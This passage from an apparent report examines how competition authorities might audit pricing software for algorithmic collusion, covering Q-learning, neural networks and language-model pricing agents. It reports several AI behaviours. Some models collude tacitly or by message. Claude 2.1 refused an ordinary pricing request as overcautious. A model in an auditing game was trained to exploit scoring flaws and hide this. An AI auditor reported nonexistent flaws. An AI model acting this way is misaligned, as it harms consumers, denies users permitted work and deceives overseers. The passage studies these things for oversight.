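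Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, raised doubts about whether the programs would threaten competition in practice. The version later published in *Management Science*, under the same title, concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. At a discount factor of 0.95, the usual choice in these simulations, a dollar of profit 100 periods from now is worth about 0.6 cents today, yet the programs in the 2020 simulations needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. The paper also objects that competitors have to use the same algorithm with the same settings, start at the same moment, and keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. It suggests that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely.

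In the most detailed re-examination so far, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed, then switched learning off and examined the finished pricing rules. Prices were again high, and a forced one-period undercut again lost money in 92 percent of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same levels from any starting point, so their return after an undercut is weak evidence of a punishment scheme.

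Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable response to each finished rule, which may involve a series of price changes instead of one undercut. This response earned 17.5 percent more on average than the program's own behaviour. In all but one of the pairs, at least one firm could have gained by deviating. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations.

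This is hard to reconcile with the average loss of 0.2 percent that Calvano and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their pairs for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts, instead of waiting for behaviour to settle, and used the original schedule for only five pairs as a check. Still, their test is more demanding than a single forced undercut, and it strengthens the case for failed learning, at least for this kind of program. *Learning to Charge More* also supports failed learning. It proves, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices, that under certain conditions Q-learning programs have at least a calculable chance of locking in supracompetitive prices once they stop experimenting, without ever learning what undercutting is worth.

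Some economists think the distinction between programs that are stuck at high prices and programs that punish each other matters less than this debate implies. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that "harm to consumers comes from supra-competitive prices", whatever rule or learning process produced them. But a court needs the distinction to decide whether two firms coordinated. An authority needs it to choose a remedy, because better learning may lower prices if the programs are stuck but may not if they are punishing each other.

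The dispute also bears on Crane's premise. The researchers still disagree about whether the programs were colluding, even though they had the objective function, all of the code, every setting and every learned number, and could rerun the market as often as they liked. A regulator who has only the objective function would have much less evidence for judging whether programs are colluding.

### German petrol stations

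Evidence from real markets is scarce, partly because firms rarely disclose what software they use. In the best-known study, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Citing the study's 2020 version, Asker and colleagues report that adopting the software appears to have coincided with a rise in stations' margins of up to 38 percent. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) goes further and cites the study as evidence of algorithmic collusion.

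In the German study, researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and higher margins alone do not show how the programs produced them. The programs could have learned to punish undercutting, failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, or followed rules that a programmer had written. The learning process in the 2020 simulations is an unlikely explanation unless the programs were trained beforehand, because a station that changed its price every hour would have set only about 26,000 prices in three years. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), there is also little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning, the method used in those simulations. The German study is a good reason to take high prices from pricing software seriously, but it doesn't show what an authority should look for in the code.

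### What an auditor can still learn from the code

Besides the objective function, the code of a self-learning system contains other informative settings, such as the discount factor, d. In the two-price example, a one-week punishment works only if d is at least 1/2. Even a permanent punishment needs a d of at least 1/3, because below that, earning 10 once and 4 forever after is better than earning 8 forever. An auditor who found a d of 0.2 could rule out any punishment scheme that keeps both prices high. The auditor would also have to check how long a period is. A discount factor of 0.95 per week describes a fairly patient seller, but at 0.95 per hour, a dollar tomorrow is worth only 29 cents today.

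The inputs show what the pricing rule can respond to. If the system receives neither the rival's prices nor anything that would reveal them, such as a sudden drop in its own sales, it cannot punish the rival for undercutting it. As with a low discount factor, this rules out genuine collusion but not high prices, since the programs that got stuck at 8.89 had no memory and gave no weight to future profits.

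Exploration is harder to interpret. The 2025 survey describes research in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they explored enough at random. Asker and colleagues found that random experiments lowered prices only partly. Calvano and colleagues got some of their highest profits with extensive exploration that gradually faded, and nearly perfect collusion when they switched random exploration off and filled the tables with high starting values. An auditor should note how much the system explores, whether exploration ever stops, and what the starting values are, but will probably have to run the system to find out how these affect prices.

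The order in which firms set prices can also affect the prices they reach. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) compares studies in which similar programs settled on a stable high price when they moved at the same time, but produced repeated price cycles when they took turns. The bookseller's code may show how often it reprices, but the order of moves also depends on when the rival reprices.

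The learning rule may be the most useful thing to read after the objective function. A few lines of code show whether the system updates its estimate only for the price it charged or also for the prices it did not charge. In the simplest market that Asker and colleagues studied, prices ended up near the monopoly level under the first rule and near cost under the second. An authority could also ask for a practical change to the rule, since just building in the knowledge that demand falls as price rises removed most of the excess over the competitive price.

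An auditor who can read both firms' code can compare the two programs. If the bookseller and its rival used the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same list of prices, and started it on the same day, the argument of den Boer and colleagues would be a reason to look for an agreement between the managers.

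## Reading the pricing rule that a system has learned

The objective function and the other settings limit what a self-learning system can do, but they don't show which pricing rule it has learned. Harrington argues that officials can examine that rule directly, because a pricing program's strategy, unlike one in a manager's head, is "in principle, observable".

### A ban on certain pricing rules

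Harrington argues that if officials can observe strategies, the law no longer has to rely on evidence of communication. He proposes that it instead prohibit certain pricing rules. Software could still charge any price, but it could not keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals. An authority would prove a breach by examining the code or by feeding data into the program and observing its prices. Since Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, Harrington would base the ban on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". Unlike Crane, who would regulate the objective a system is given, Harrington would regulate how it responds to rivals.

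The hard part is deciding which rules to prohibit. Harrington suggests judging a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio:

```
                     probability that the ban covers a collusive rule
likelihood ratio  =  --------------------------------------------------
                     probability that the ban covers a competitive rule
```

Suppose officials test three bans on a set of pricing rules they already know to be collusive or competitive. A broad ban on every rule that responds to a rival's past prices catches 95 percent of the collusive rules but also 60 percent of the competitive ones, a ratio of about 1.6. A narrower ban covers only rules that respond to a rival's undercutting with a temporary price cut and then return to the high price. It catches 70 percent of the collusive rules and 5 percent of the competitive ones, a ratio of 14. A third ban catches 10 percent of the collusive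 rules and 0.5 percent of the competitive ones. Its ratio is 20, but it misses 90 percent of the collusive rules. Harrington therefore recommends a reasonably high ratio rather than the highest possible one.

Even a ratio of 14 can lead to many false accusations if collusion is rare. If 20 of the 1,000 pricing rules in use are collusive, the second ban would catch 14 of them, along with 49 competitive rules.

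Harrington doesn't claim to know which properties to ban. He proposes a research programme to find out:

1. Run learning systems in simulated markets, using different learning rules and market conditions, and record when prices end up competitive and when they end up supracompetitive.
2. Examine the resulting pricing rules for properties that are present when prices are supracompetitive and absent when they are competitive.
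3. Run the simulations again with those properties prohibited, and check that high prices become rarer and that competitive prices are not distorted.

The dispute over failed learning complicates the second step. If some programs charge high prices only because they never learned that undercutting is profitable, comparing high-price and low-price markets will reveal signs of poor learning as well as collusion.

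A more basic objection is that reacting to rivals is part of competing. This was Judge Breyer's reason for thinking that courts could not remedy interdependent pricing, and it applies to software too. A bookseller that cuts its price because its rival has done so is usually doing what competition law is meant to encourage. In a market with only two possible prices, Harrington would prohibit any rule that depends on the rival's past prices, but he says in a footnote that he does not suggest this for real markets.

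Harrington answers the objection by arguing that the benefits of pricing software have other sources. The software estimates demand, finds the best price for current conditions, adjusts quickly when they change, and tailors prices to customers. None of this requires influencing what rivals will charge later. But current conditions include rivals' prices. If a program matches every price cut within the hour, its user's customers get a better price today, but the rival may also learn that cutting prices wins no customers. Harrington accepts that if every feature useful for collusion were also useful for efficiency, no ban would have a high likelihood ratio. He thinks the two sets of features are quite distinct, but says this is a preliminary view that needs rigorous study.

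### Reading a table of learned values

Static testing is easiest for Q-learning programs, which keep a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation. An auditor can read the program's current pricing rule from the table by noting the price with the highest estimate in each situation.

Take the two-price market again, where the firms earn 8 each at the high price and 4 each at the low one, and a firm that undercuts earns 10 while the other earns 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the rival follows the punishing rule, which charges the low price only after a week in which exactly one firm did. If the bookseller's program has learned perfectly, its table contains these values:

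| Last week's prices | Value of high price | Value of low price | Program charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 80 | 78.4 | High |
| Both low | 80 | 78.4 | High |
| Only the bookseller low | 69.4 | 76 | Low |
| Only the rival low | 69.4 | 76 | Low |

Each value is this week's profit plus 0.9 times the best value available next week. After equal prices, charging high earns 8 every week from then on, so it is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9), or 80. After unequal prices, the rival charges low. If the bookseller also charges low, it earns 4 and prices are equal again, so charging low is worth 4 + 0.9 × 80, or 76. If it charges high, it earns 1 and prices stay unequal, so charging high is worth 1 + 0.9 × 76, or 69.4. Undercutting after equal prices earns 10 but leaves prices unequal, so it is worth 10 + 0.9 × 76, or 78.4.

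If the same program had learned against a rival that always charges the low price, the low price would be worth 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40, and the high price 1 + 0.9 × 40, or 37. All four rows would contain these two numbers, so the program would charge the low price in every situation.

The two cases have the same source code, including the objective function, the learning rule and the discount factor, and differ only in the learned table. To look for punishment, an auditor can compare two rows that differ only in the rival's last price. In the first table, a bookseller that charged a high price last week does so again if the rival also charged a high price, but charges a low price if the rival undercut it. In the second table, it charges a low price either way. The punishment in the first table only narrowly deters undercutting. Undercutting is worth 1.6 less than keeping the price high, so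 it would be the better choice if it earned more than 11.6 in the first week instead of 10.

Calvano and colleagues ran early simulations of a market like this, with two firms, two prices and eight values per program. Harrington reports that the programs started out charging the low price in every situation. After learning, they still did so 18.3 percent of the time and used the one-period punishing rule 43 percent of the time. The rules can be counted this way because there are only 16 ways to assign one of two prices to each of four situations.

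With 15 possible prices, a rule has 225 entries, one for each situation, so an auditor needs a way to read it other than entry by entry. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who examined 2,048 learned rules of this size, first wrote two rules by hand for comparison, both of which punish a rival for undercutting. One charges the competitive price for as long as the rival undercuts, then returns to the high price. The other never returns to the high price. On a chart that colours each entry by its price, the handwritten rules form clean bands, while the learned rules look like random speckle.

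They also looked up how each program would respond to every possible price of its rival, assuming its own last price was the usual one. They compared these responses with the ones that would earn the most in a single period. The rank correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84, where 1 means the same ordering and −1 the reverse. The tables could hold a punishing rule, as the handwritten ones proved, but the programs had not learned one that a reader could recognise.

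The speckle appears because, as a program stops experimenting, it visits only situations close to its usual prices. Many other entries keep their starting values or reflect only a handful of trials. An auditor may mistake a low price left over from the start of training for a threat. This might not matter under Harrington's ban, since the program would charge the low price if the situation arose. But an auditor who wants to know what the program has learned needs to distinguish learned prices from leftover ones, and a record of how often the program updated each entry would help.

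### Why a neural network is harder to read

A neural network stores its pricing rule in learned parameters, not in rows that can be looked up. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained pricing networks with two inner layers of 128 units each. Every unit multiplies its inputs by learned parameters, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The last layer produces six numbers, one for each move the program can make, and the program picks the move with the highest number. The network is small by current standards but has about 65,000 learned parameters. Changing one parameter can alter the price in many situations, and thousands of parameters affect the price in any one situation.

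The parameters also have no fixed meaning on their own. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) reordered the units of two small networks and reversed the signs of half of those units. This changed every parameter but not the networks' outputs. An auditor who compared the bookseller's parameter files from March and June could find different numbers throughout, even though the pricing rule had not changed.

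Harrington expected this difficulty. He wrote that in deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, the link between the code and a choice is too complex to sort out, so static testing was unlikely to be effective in practice. The problem already affects real markets. According to Banerjee, the pricing software in the study of German petrol stations relies on neural networks. In the simulations of *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning programs in some runs.

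Liu and Yang recently tested whether AI can read learned parameters that people cannot. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated hospital patients and planted a known relationship in most of them, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. They then gave the parameters to GPT-6 Astra, a large language model. Without any tools, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 parameters. On networks with 3,457 parameters, it found the threshold in all three attempts but a relationship between two inputs in only one of three.

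When Liu and Yang let the model run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 parameters. It did equally well when it could see only the network's outputs and not its parameters, so its success came from being able to experiment on the network.

Other evidence on unaided reading is mixed. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), Liu and Yang report that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 small medical networks using only their parameters, although simple programs were faster. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the same model often misidentified the training data of small image-recognition networks. It mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for ones trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images. None of these networks set prices,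 and a pricing rule that depends on several weeks of history may be harder to recover than a medical risk score.

### A pricing network designed to be readable

Banerjee avoided much of the problem by giving the network inputs and outputs that a person can understand. The simulated market has two sellers and 15 possible prices, and the simulator stores both sellers' prices for the last eight periods. There are more than six billion billion such histories. Banerjee compressed them into four facts:

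- the seller's own price level, in five bands
- the rival's price level, in five bands
- the rival's latest movement, which can be a sharp drop, a mild drop, no change, a mild rise or a sharp rise
- how long that movement has lasted, in three bands

This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375 situations. In each one, the network chooses among six moves: pricing four, three or one steps below the rival's current price, matching it, or pricing one or three steps above it. A step is about 0.08.

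Banerjee trained 100 pairs of networks for a million periods each. The average price after training was 1.646, between the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. Banerjee then moved the rival's price by two or three steps and held it there for five periods to see how the networks responded.

| Change in rival's price | Average change in the network's price |
|---|---|
| Up two steps | Up 1.27 steps |
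| Up three steps | Up 0.84 steps |
| Down two steps | Down 0.73 steps |
| Down three steps | Down 0.94 steps |

Banerjee concludes that the networks punish price cuts and go along with price rises, as human colluders would. The Q-learning programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied usually cut their prices in response to either.

But this pattern is weak evidence of collusion by itself. A competitive seller of a similar product would also lower or raise its price when its rival did. The six moves also build in some of the response, because they are all relative to the rival's current price. A network that always chose "match" would follow the rival up and down without having learned anything about punishment. Such a network would also fall under a ban on rules that depend on rivals' past prices.

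Another of Banerjee's tests provides stronger evidence. In 800 trials, Banerjee started from high prices, forced one seller to undercut the other by three steps, and then let both networks price freely again. On average, the undercut earned an extra 0.042 immediately but lost 0.288 later, so it was unprofitable. The test covers only one forced cut, however, and a better-planned series of price changes might be profitable, as it was in the Q-learning simulations.

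The readable design also lets researchers compare what two sets of networks have learned. Banerjee trained a second set in a market where buyers could commit some of their purchases in advance to a seller that undercut its rival by enough. These commitments protected that seller from later punishment. The average price fell to 1.565. Banerjee then presented both sets with the same situations, in which prices were high and the rival had not changed its price. The second set cut its price in 46.9 percent of cases, compared with 18.4 percent for the first.

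Banerjee's networks distinguish only 375 situations, so an auditor could run a network on each one and write down its entire pricing rule. That would be impossible for a network that received the raw price histories. Banerjee's method makes a new system readable, but does not recover the rule of a system that a firm already uses. An authority could encourage firms to build pricing software this way, which would follow Kroll and colleagues' advice to design systems for inspection. The authority would have to choose the summary of past prices that the networks receive carefully, because it can affect what they learn. Banerjee cites a 2026 study by Kitamura and Fujita of markets with three firms, in which programs that received the lowest and second-lowest prices could collude more strongly than programs that received more conventional summaries.

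### Approximating a network with a simpler rule

An auditor can build a surrogate model of an existing network, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as an interpretable substitute for a system's opaque rule. The auditor runs the network on many inputs, records its prices, and fits a simpler model to them, such as a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions). For the bookseller, the result might be "if the rival cut its price last week, charge $12; otherwise, charge $15".

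Firms can use the same technique to set prices. In *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2020) turned a complex model of what customers would pay into a tree that sorts customers into groups and sets a price for each. If a firm charges the prices in the tree, an auditor can read the actual pricing rule. But if the firm keeps using the complex model, the tree is only a description of that model and may be wrong.

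*ORCAID* (2026) produces if-then rules that describe neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. It illustrates two ways to judge such rules, by how closely their actions match the network's and by how well they perform the task. An auditor should care mainly about the match, because two pricing rules can earn the same profit but treat rivals differently.

Closeness can also be misleading if the auditor measures it only on ordinary weeks. Suppose the bookseller's network has learned the punishing rule and the rival undercuts it once every hundred weeks. A surrogate that always charges the high price agrees with the network in 99 weeks out of 100, but it misses the week of punishment, which is what the auditor was looking for. On the four situations in the table of learned values, weighted equally, the same surrogate agrees with the network only half the time.

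### Checking that the approximation is faithful

An auditor can first compare the surrogate with the network on inputs not used to fit it, and report the results separately for rare but important situations, such as the week after an undercut. A second study by Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gives an idea of how closely a surrogate can match a model. GPT-6 Astra wrote surrogates for 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, using only the models' outputs. On later patients, the surrogates reproduced an average of 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. They did worst on neural networks, at 94.1 percent.

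These surrogates had a median of 128 terms, too many for a person to take in at a glance. A simpler kind with 42 terms reproduced 95.9 percent. An auditor of pricing software would face the same trade-off between a rule's length and its accuracy.

An auditor can miss a particular fault even when the overall fit is good, so it helps to test the audit by planting one. Liu and Yang added a known flaw to 24 of the 32 models, such as predicting too low a risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits and missed only the smallest reversal of a risk factor. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. For pricing, an auditor could add a punishing rule to a copy of the bookseller's network and check whether the surrogate reveals it. If it doesn't, finding no punishment in the original network's surrogate is only weak evidence that the network doesn't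 punish.

The auditor should also try the method on a network known to be harmless, because the method may report problems that aren't there. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. Across all the audits, Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reported problems, and 60 percent of them failed their test. Most of the failures were real features of the models but too small to count, though 15 percent of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. An auditor should therefore check each important claim against the network itself. If the bookseller in the surrogate cuts its price to $12 after an undercut, the auditor can give the network an undercut and check whether it also charges $12.

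Explanations from the firm need at least as much checking. A firm might explain a single decision by saying, for instance, that it raised a price on Tuesday because stock was low. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested LIME, a method that explains a decision by approximating the model around that one case. On three credit datasets, the explanations had false positive rates of 3 to 20 percent, meaning some applicants fitted an explanation for a positive decision even though the model had decided against them.

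A dishonest firm could also invent its explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proved that outsiders who see only decisions and their explanations may need a very large number of both to detect the deception, particularly when the model has many inputs. An authority that can obtain the network would do better to fit its own surrogate model.

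## When a system's learned aim differs from the one it was given

An auditor who has worked out a system's pricing rule may find that the rule doesn't serve the objective in the code. Crane's third premise, that a system solves the problem its programmers set, rules this out.

The Q-learning programs that got stuck at high prices already count against the premise, since they failed to maximise profit even in the market where they learned. A system can also learn well and still do something the firm never wanted. Sometimes the objective function describes the firm's wishes badly, and sometimes the objective is sound but training produces a rule that works only while conditions stay the same.

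### When the formula leaves something out

Suppose the bookseller's software again estimates weekly sales of 100 copies at $10, 80 at $12 and 50 at $14. The novel costs $6, so the recorded profits are $400, $480 and $400, and the software charges $12. But nobody records returns. Customers send back 5 copies a week at $10, 20 at $12 and 15 at $14, a larger share at each higher price. The shop refunds the full price and throws the worn copies away. The true profits are $350, $240 and $190, so the manager would have preferred a price of $10.

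Computer scientists call this a misspecified objective. The software solved exactly the problem it was given, so Crane's premise still holds. The mistake is in the formula, which has no term for returns. An auditor can spot the omission, but first has to learn from the manager or the firm's documents that the shop accepts returns.

Under Crane's plan, a regulator would approve the objective function and so would have to deal with such omissions. A formula for the benefit to society has many more terms than one for a bookseller's profit, so it is easier to leave some out, and a capable system would optimise the incomplete formula.

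### When training teaches the wrong rule

A sound objective can also lead to the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves as intended in training but competently does something else under new conditions. The best-known demonstration is in a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained programs to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the programs still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

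The programs had been rewarded only for reaching the coin, and the reward was correct every time. Nobody had programmed them to run to the right, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had led to the same score throughout training, so the feedback did not favour either aim.

The same thing could happen to a pricing system. In a hypothetical example, the bookseller trains a neural network on two years of sales, with all costs and returns entered correctly. During that time the rival charges between $13 and $16 for the novel, and the most profitable price is always a dollar below the rival's. The network learns to charge a dollar less than the rival, and the manager then switches learning off. Later the rival clears its warehouse and sells the novel for $6.50. The network charges $5.50 and sells 130 copies a week at a loss of 50 cents each, or $65 in total. At $11 the shop would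 have sold 20 copies a week to loyal customers and earned $100.

An auditor who had read only the objective function would have expected a price of $11. If the bookseller were dominant, an authority could also mistake its below-cost prices for an attempt to drive the rival out, even though the firm had asked only for profit.

Crane could reply that the programmers had set the narrower problem of earning as much as possible in markets like those in the training data. That is a fair description, and the network did solve that problem. But a regulator would then have to read the training data as well, and even that wouldn't show which aim the network had learned, because both "maximise profit" and "charge a dollar less than the rival" fit the two years of data perfectly. To find out, somebody would have to examine the network or test it on a price outside the old range.

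Some safeguards work whatever the network has learned. A line of ordinary code that stops the price from falling below $6 would have prevented the loss, and an auditor can read that line. Continued learning would help too, because the network would receive the losses as feedback and eventually change its rule. But that might be slow, and the auditor would then have to examine a rule that keeps changing.

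### Language models follow an instruction, not a formula

A pricing program that uses a large language model may contain no profit formula. The bookseller's manager writes an instruction in English, and the program sends it to the model along with recent prices and sales. The model returns text containing a price.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes how developers train these models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In posttraining, the developer adjusts it to make people as satisfied as possible with its answers. Both stages have an objective function, but neither function includes the price of books. The model's tendencies as a seller come from training that the bookseller did not carry out and usually cannot inspect.

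When the three economists asked Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, to set prices for a monopolist, it stopped cooperating within six periods in two of three runs. In one refusal, it wrote that pricing advice "could potentially manipulate prices". An auditor could not have predicted this from the instruction, which asked only for help in setting a profitable price.

Crane's third premise has to change to fit such a system. The instruction replaces the objective function, and the premise becomes that the model will follow the instruction. This is worth testing because firms have started to use the technology. Fish and colleagues mention reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI for pricing.

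### What two language models charged

Fish and colleagues put language models into the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. Two firms sell similar products for 300 periods. In each period, each model receives its firm's cost, a warning against very high prices, and up to 100 periods of prices, sales and profits. The models keep no memory between calls, so each one writes down its plans and insights and receives them again in the next period. The prompts don't include the demand function or reveal that the rival is a computer, and the two models can communicate only through their prices.

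Both versions of the instructions in the main experiment made long-run profit the "top priority". One then told GPT-4 to explore different strategies but added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The economists ran 21 sessions with each version.

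Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The version that mentioned undercutting led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive level and the monopoly price of 1.92. The version that only repeated the importance of profit led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The models needed no training in the market, while the Q-learning programs of 2020 had needed hundreds of thousands of periods.

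A manager might choose either sentence without much thought, and an auditor would find neither suspicious. The prices might have differed because only one version included the information that lower prices increase sales, which had reduced prices in Asker and colleagues' Q-learning simulations. Fish and colleagues tested this by asking new copies of the model whether undercutting usually sells more. With either instruction, the answer was yes in all 20 attempts, so the extra information doesn't explain the difference in prices.

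In another experiment, the economists took the version that mentioned undercutting and added that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", which should have made collusion less attractive. In the 2020 simulations, reducing the discount factor to 0.35 had removed most of the gain from collusion. In the 12 sessions with language models, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the addition. The comparison with the simulations isn't exact, because the sentence doesn't specify how strong the preference should be, and even a very patient seller prefers a dollar today to a dollar later. This vagueness is itself a problem for auditors, because a sentence about patience, unlike a discount factor in code, may have no effect on the calculation.

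The problem seems to persist in newer models. In February 2026 the economists repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had led to the highest prices. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits averaged 27.2 per firm, a little less than halfway from the competitive profit of 22.3 to the monopoly profit of 33.8.

### Why the prices stayed high

The models' written plans provide evidence that a table of learned values does not. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from the plans and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and they came more often from the sessions with higher prices.

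A model's explanation of its behaviour may not match the process that produced it, so the economists also ran an experiment on the plans. They went back to an early period of a finished session, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average than the original ones. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. These are small changes in a market where the competitive and monopoly prices are 0.45 apart, and erasing the insights may have contributed to them. Still, opposite sentences moved prices in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the plans affect the price.

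Whether this was collusion in Harrington's sense is less certain. In the sessions with higher prices, when a rival's price was a dollar lower in one period, a model's price was about 10 cents lower in the next. In the other sessions, it was about 2 cents lower. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but, as with Banerjee's networks, following a rival's price is weak evidence by itself. They did not calculate the most profitable response to each model's strategy, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later did for Q-learning. That would be difficult because a language model's strategy can depend on a hundred periods of history and on anything it has written in its notes.

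If the bookseller keeps the notes, an auditor can still use them as a readable record of each pricing decision, written at the time. A line such as "hold at $15 so that the rival has no reason to cut" would be a strong lead, though the auditor would have to check whether the model usually acts on such lines. Finding no such lines would mean much less, since only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war even when the experimenters knew that prices were high.

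Asking the model directly is less useful. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who has no wish to collude and asks ChatGPT whether it would lead the firm into a cartel. When they tested this in October 2024, the answer was that it would not. Several merchants could get the same assurance, let it set their prices in good faith, and still end up charging supracompetitive prices.

### One instruction, four models

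If the instruction determined the outcome, changing the model would make little difference. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in a simulated market with four sellers. Each seller was a language model instructed to maximise cumulative profit over the long run, and the instruction did not mention undercutting or coordination. Lee used the cheapest available models from four developers, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, and ran 11 kinds of market 20 times each for 200 periods. Four kinds used a single model, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one used all four models.

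Collusion is harder with four sellers because undercutting is so profitable. A seller that charges 1.50 while the other three charge the monopoly price of 2.05 increases its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The results below are for markets in which all four sellers used the same model. Profits are on the same scale as in the 2020 simulations, where 0 percent is competitive profit and 100 percent is monopoly profit.

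| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72 percent |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24 percent |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

An auditor would have found the same instruction, to maximise profit, in all four markets. The last result doesn't mean that the GPT sellers competed, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too many customers buy nothing, and never settled down. These sellers ended up with high prices and poor profits.

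Such a seller may not have a learned aim at all. In its summary of *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 paper, Anthropic asks whether failing systems pursue goals that nobody intended or act in ways that further no goal. The GPT sellers look more like the latter. An auditor who assumes that every system has a consistent aim may therefore attribute one to a system that has none.

Mixed markets with Gemini sellers tended to be more collusive than the single-model markets they were built from, because Gemini started with the highest prices and stayed highest. But of the three models that made money from high prices, Gemini earned the least. The others charged a few cents less and took its customers, and once prices had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. This makes it harder to infer an aim from profits, because the seller that gains most from high prices may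 not be the one that raised them.

These were small, cheap models that could do little reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The comparison between models is more reliable because all four had the same instruction and market. An auditor should at least record which model and version a firm used on which dates, because the pricing rule may change when the supplier replaces the model, even if the bookseller's code and instruction stay the same.

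### Forbidding collusion in the instruction

Telling a language model not to collude may not stop it from doing so. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test of this in markets where firms choose how much of two products to sell instead of setting prices. It builds on a 2024 study in which language models divided such a market between them without communicating, each withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply. According to Lee's summary of the 2026 test, banning collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but an enforcement mechanism outside the models did.

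This is a problem for any audit that examines only the instruction. The auditor would find an explicit ban on collusion, which is better evidence of good intentions than most firms could offer, but the market might still be collusive. The ban may help the firm show what the manager wanted, but it would be weak evidence of what the system does. A US Justice Department official took a similar view in May 2026, saying "'The model did it' is not compliance," in remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues.

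The sellers in all these experiments had no way to message each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, part of its simulated-business benchmark Vending-Bench, in which models had ways to communicate and used them to collude. Outside experiments, an agent that runs a shop may well have an email account. Collusion by message could be easier to prove in court than silent price-matching, because messages between sellers are the kind of evidence courts already look for in cases about agreements. It remains unsettled, though, whether a firm is liable for messages its software wrote.

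### Looking for a hidden aim

The tendencies in these experiments were by-products of general training. A developer or supplier could also deliberately train a model to pursue an aim, such as favouring one supplier's products or never starting a price war. Researchers have used auditing games to study whether an auditor would find such an aim. In these games, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim or behaviour, and another team tries to find it. None of the models set prices, but the games are the best available evidence on how well such searches work.

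In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first prominent auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and then to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI auditors did at the same game. A single auditor found the objective 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Combining the findings of many auditors raised the success rate to 42 percent. The most important tools were for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data. A bookseller that rents a model from a supplier would have neither, and an authority would probably have to get them from the developer.

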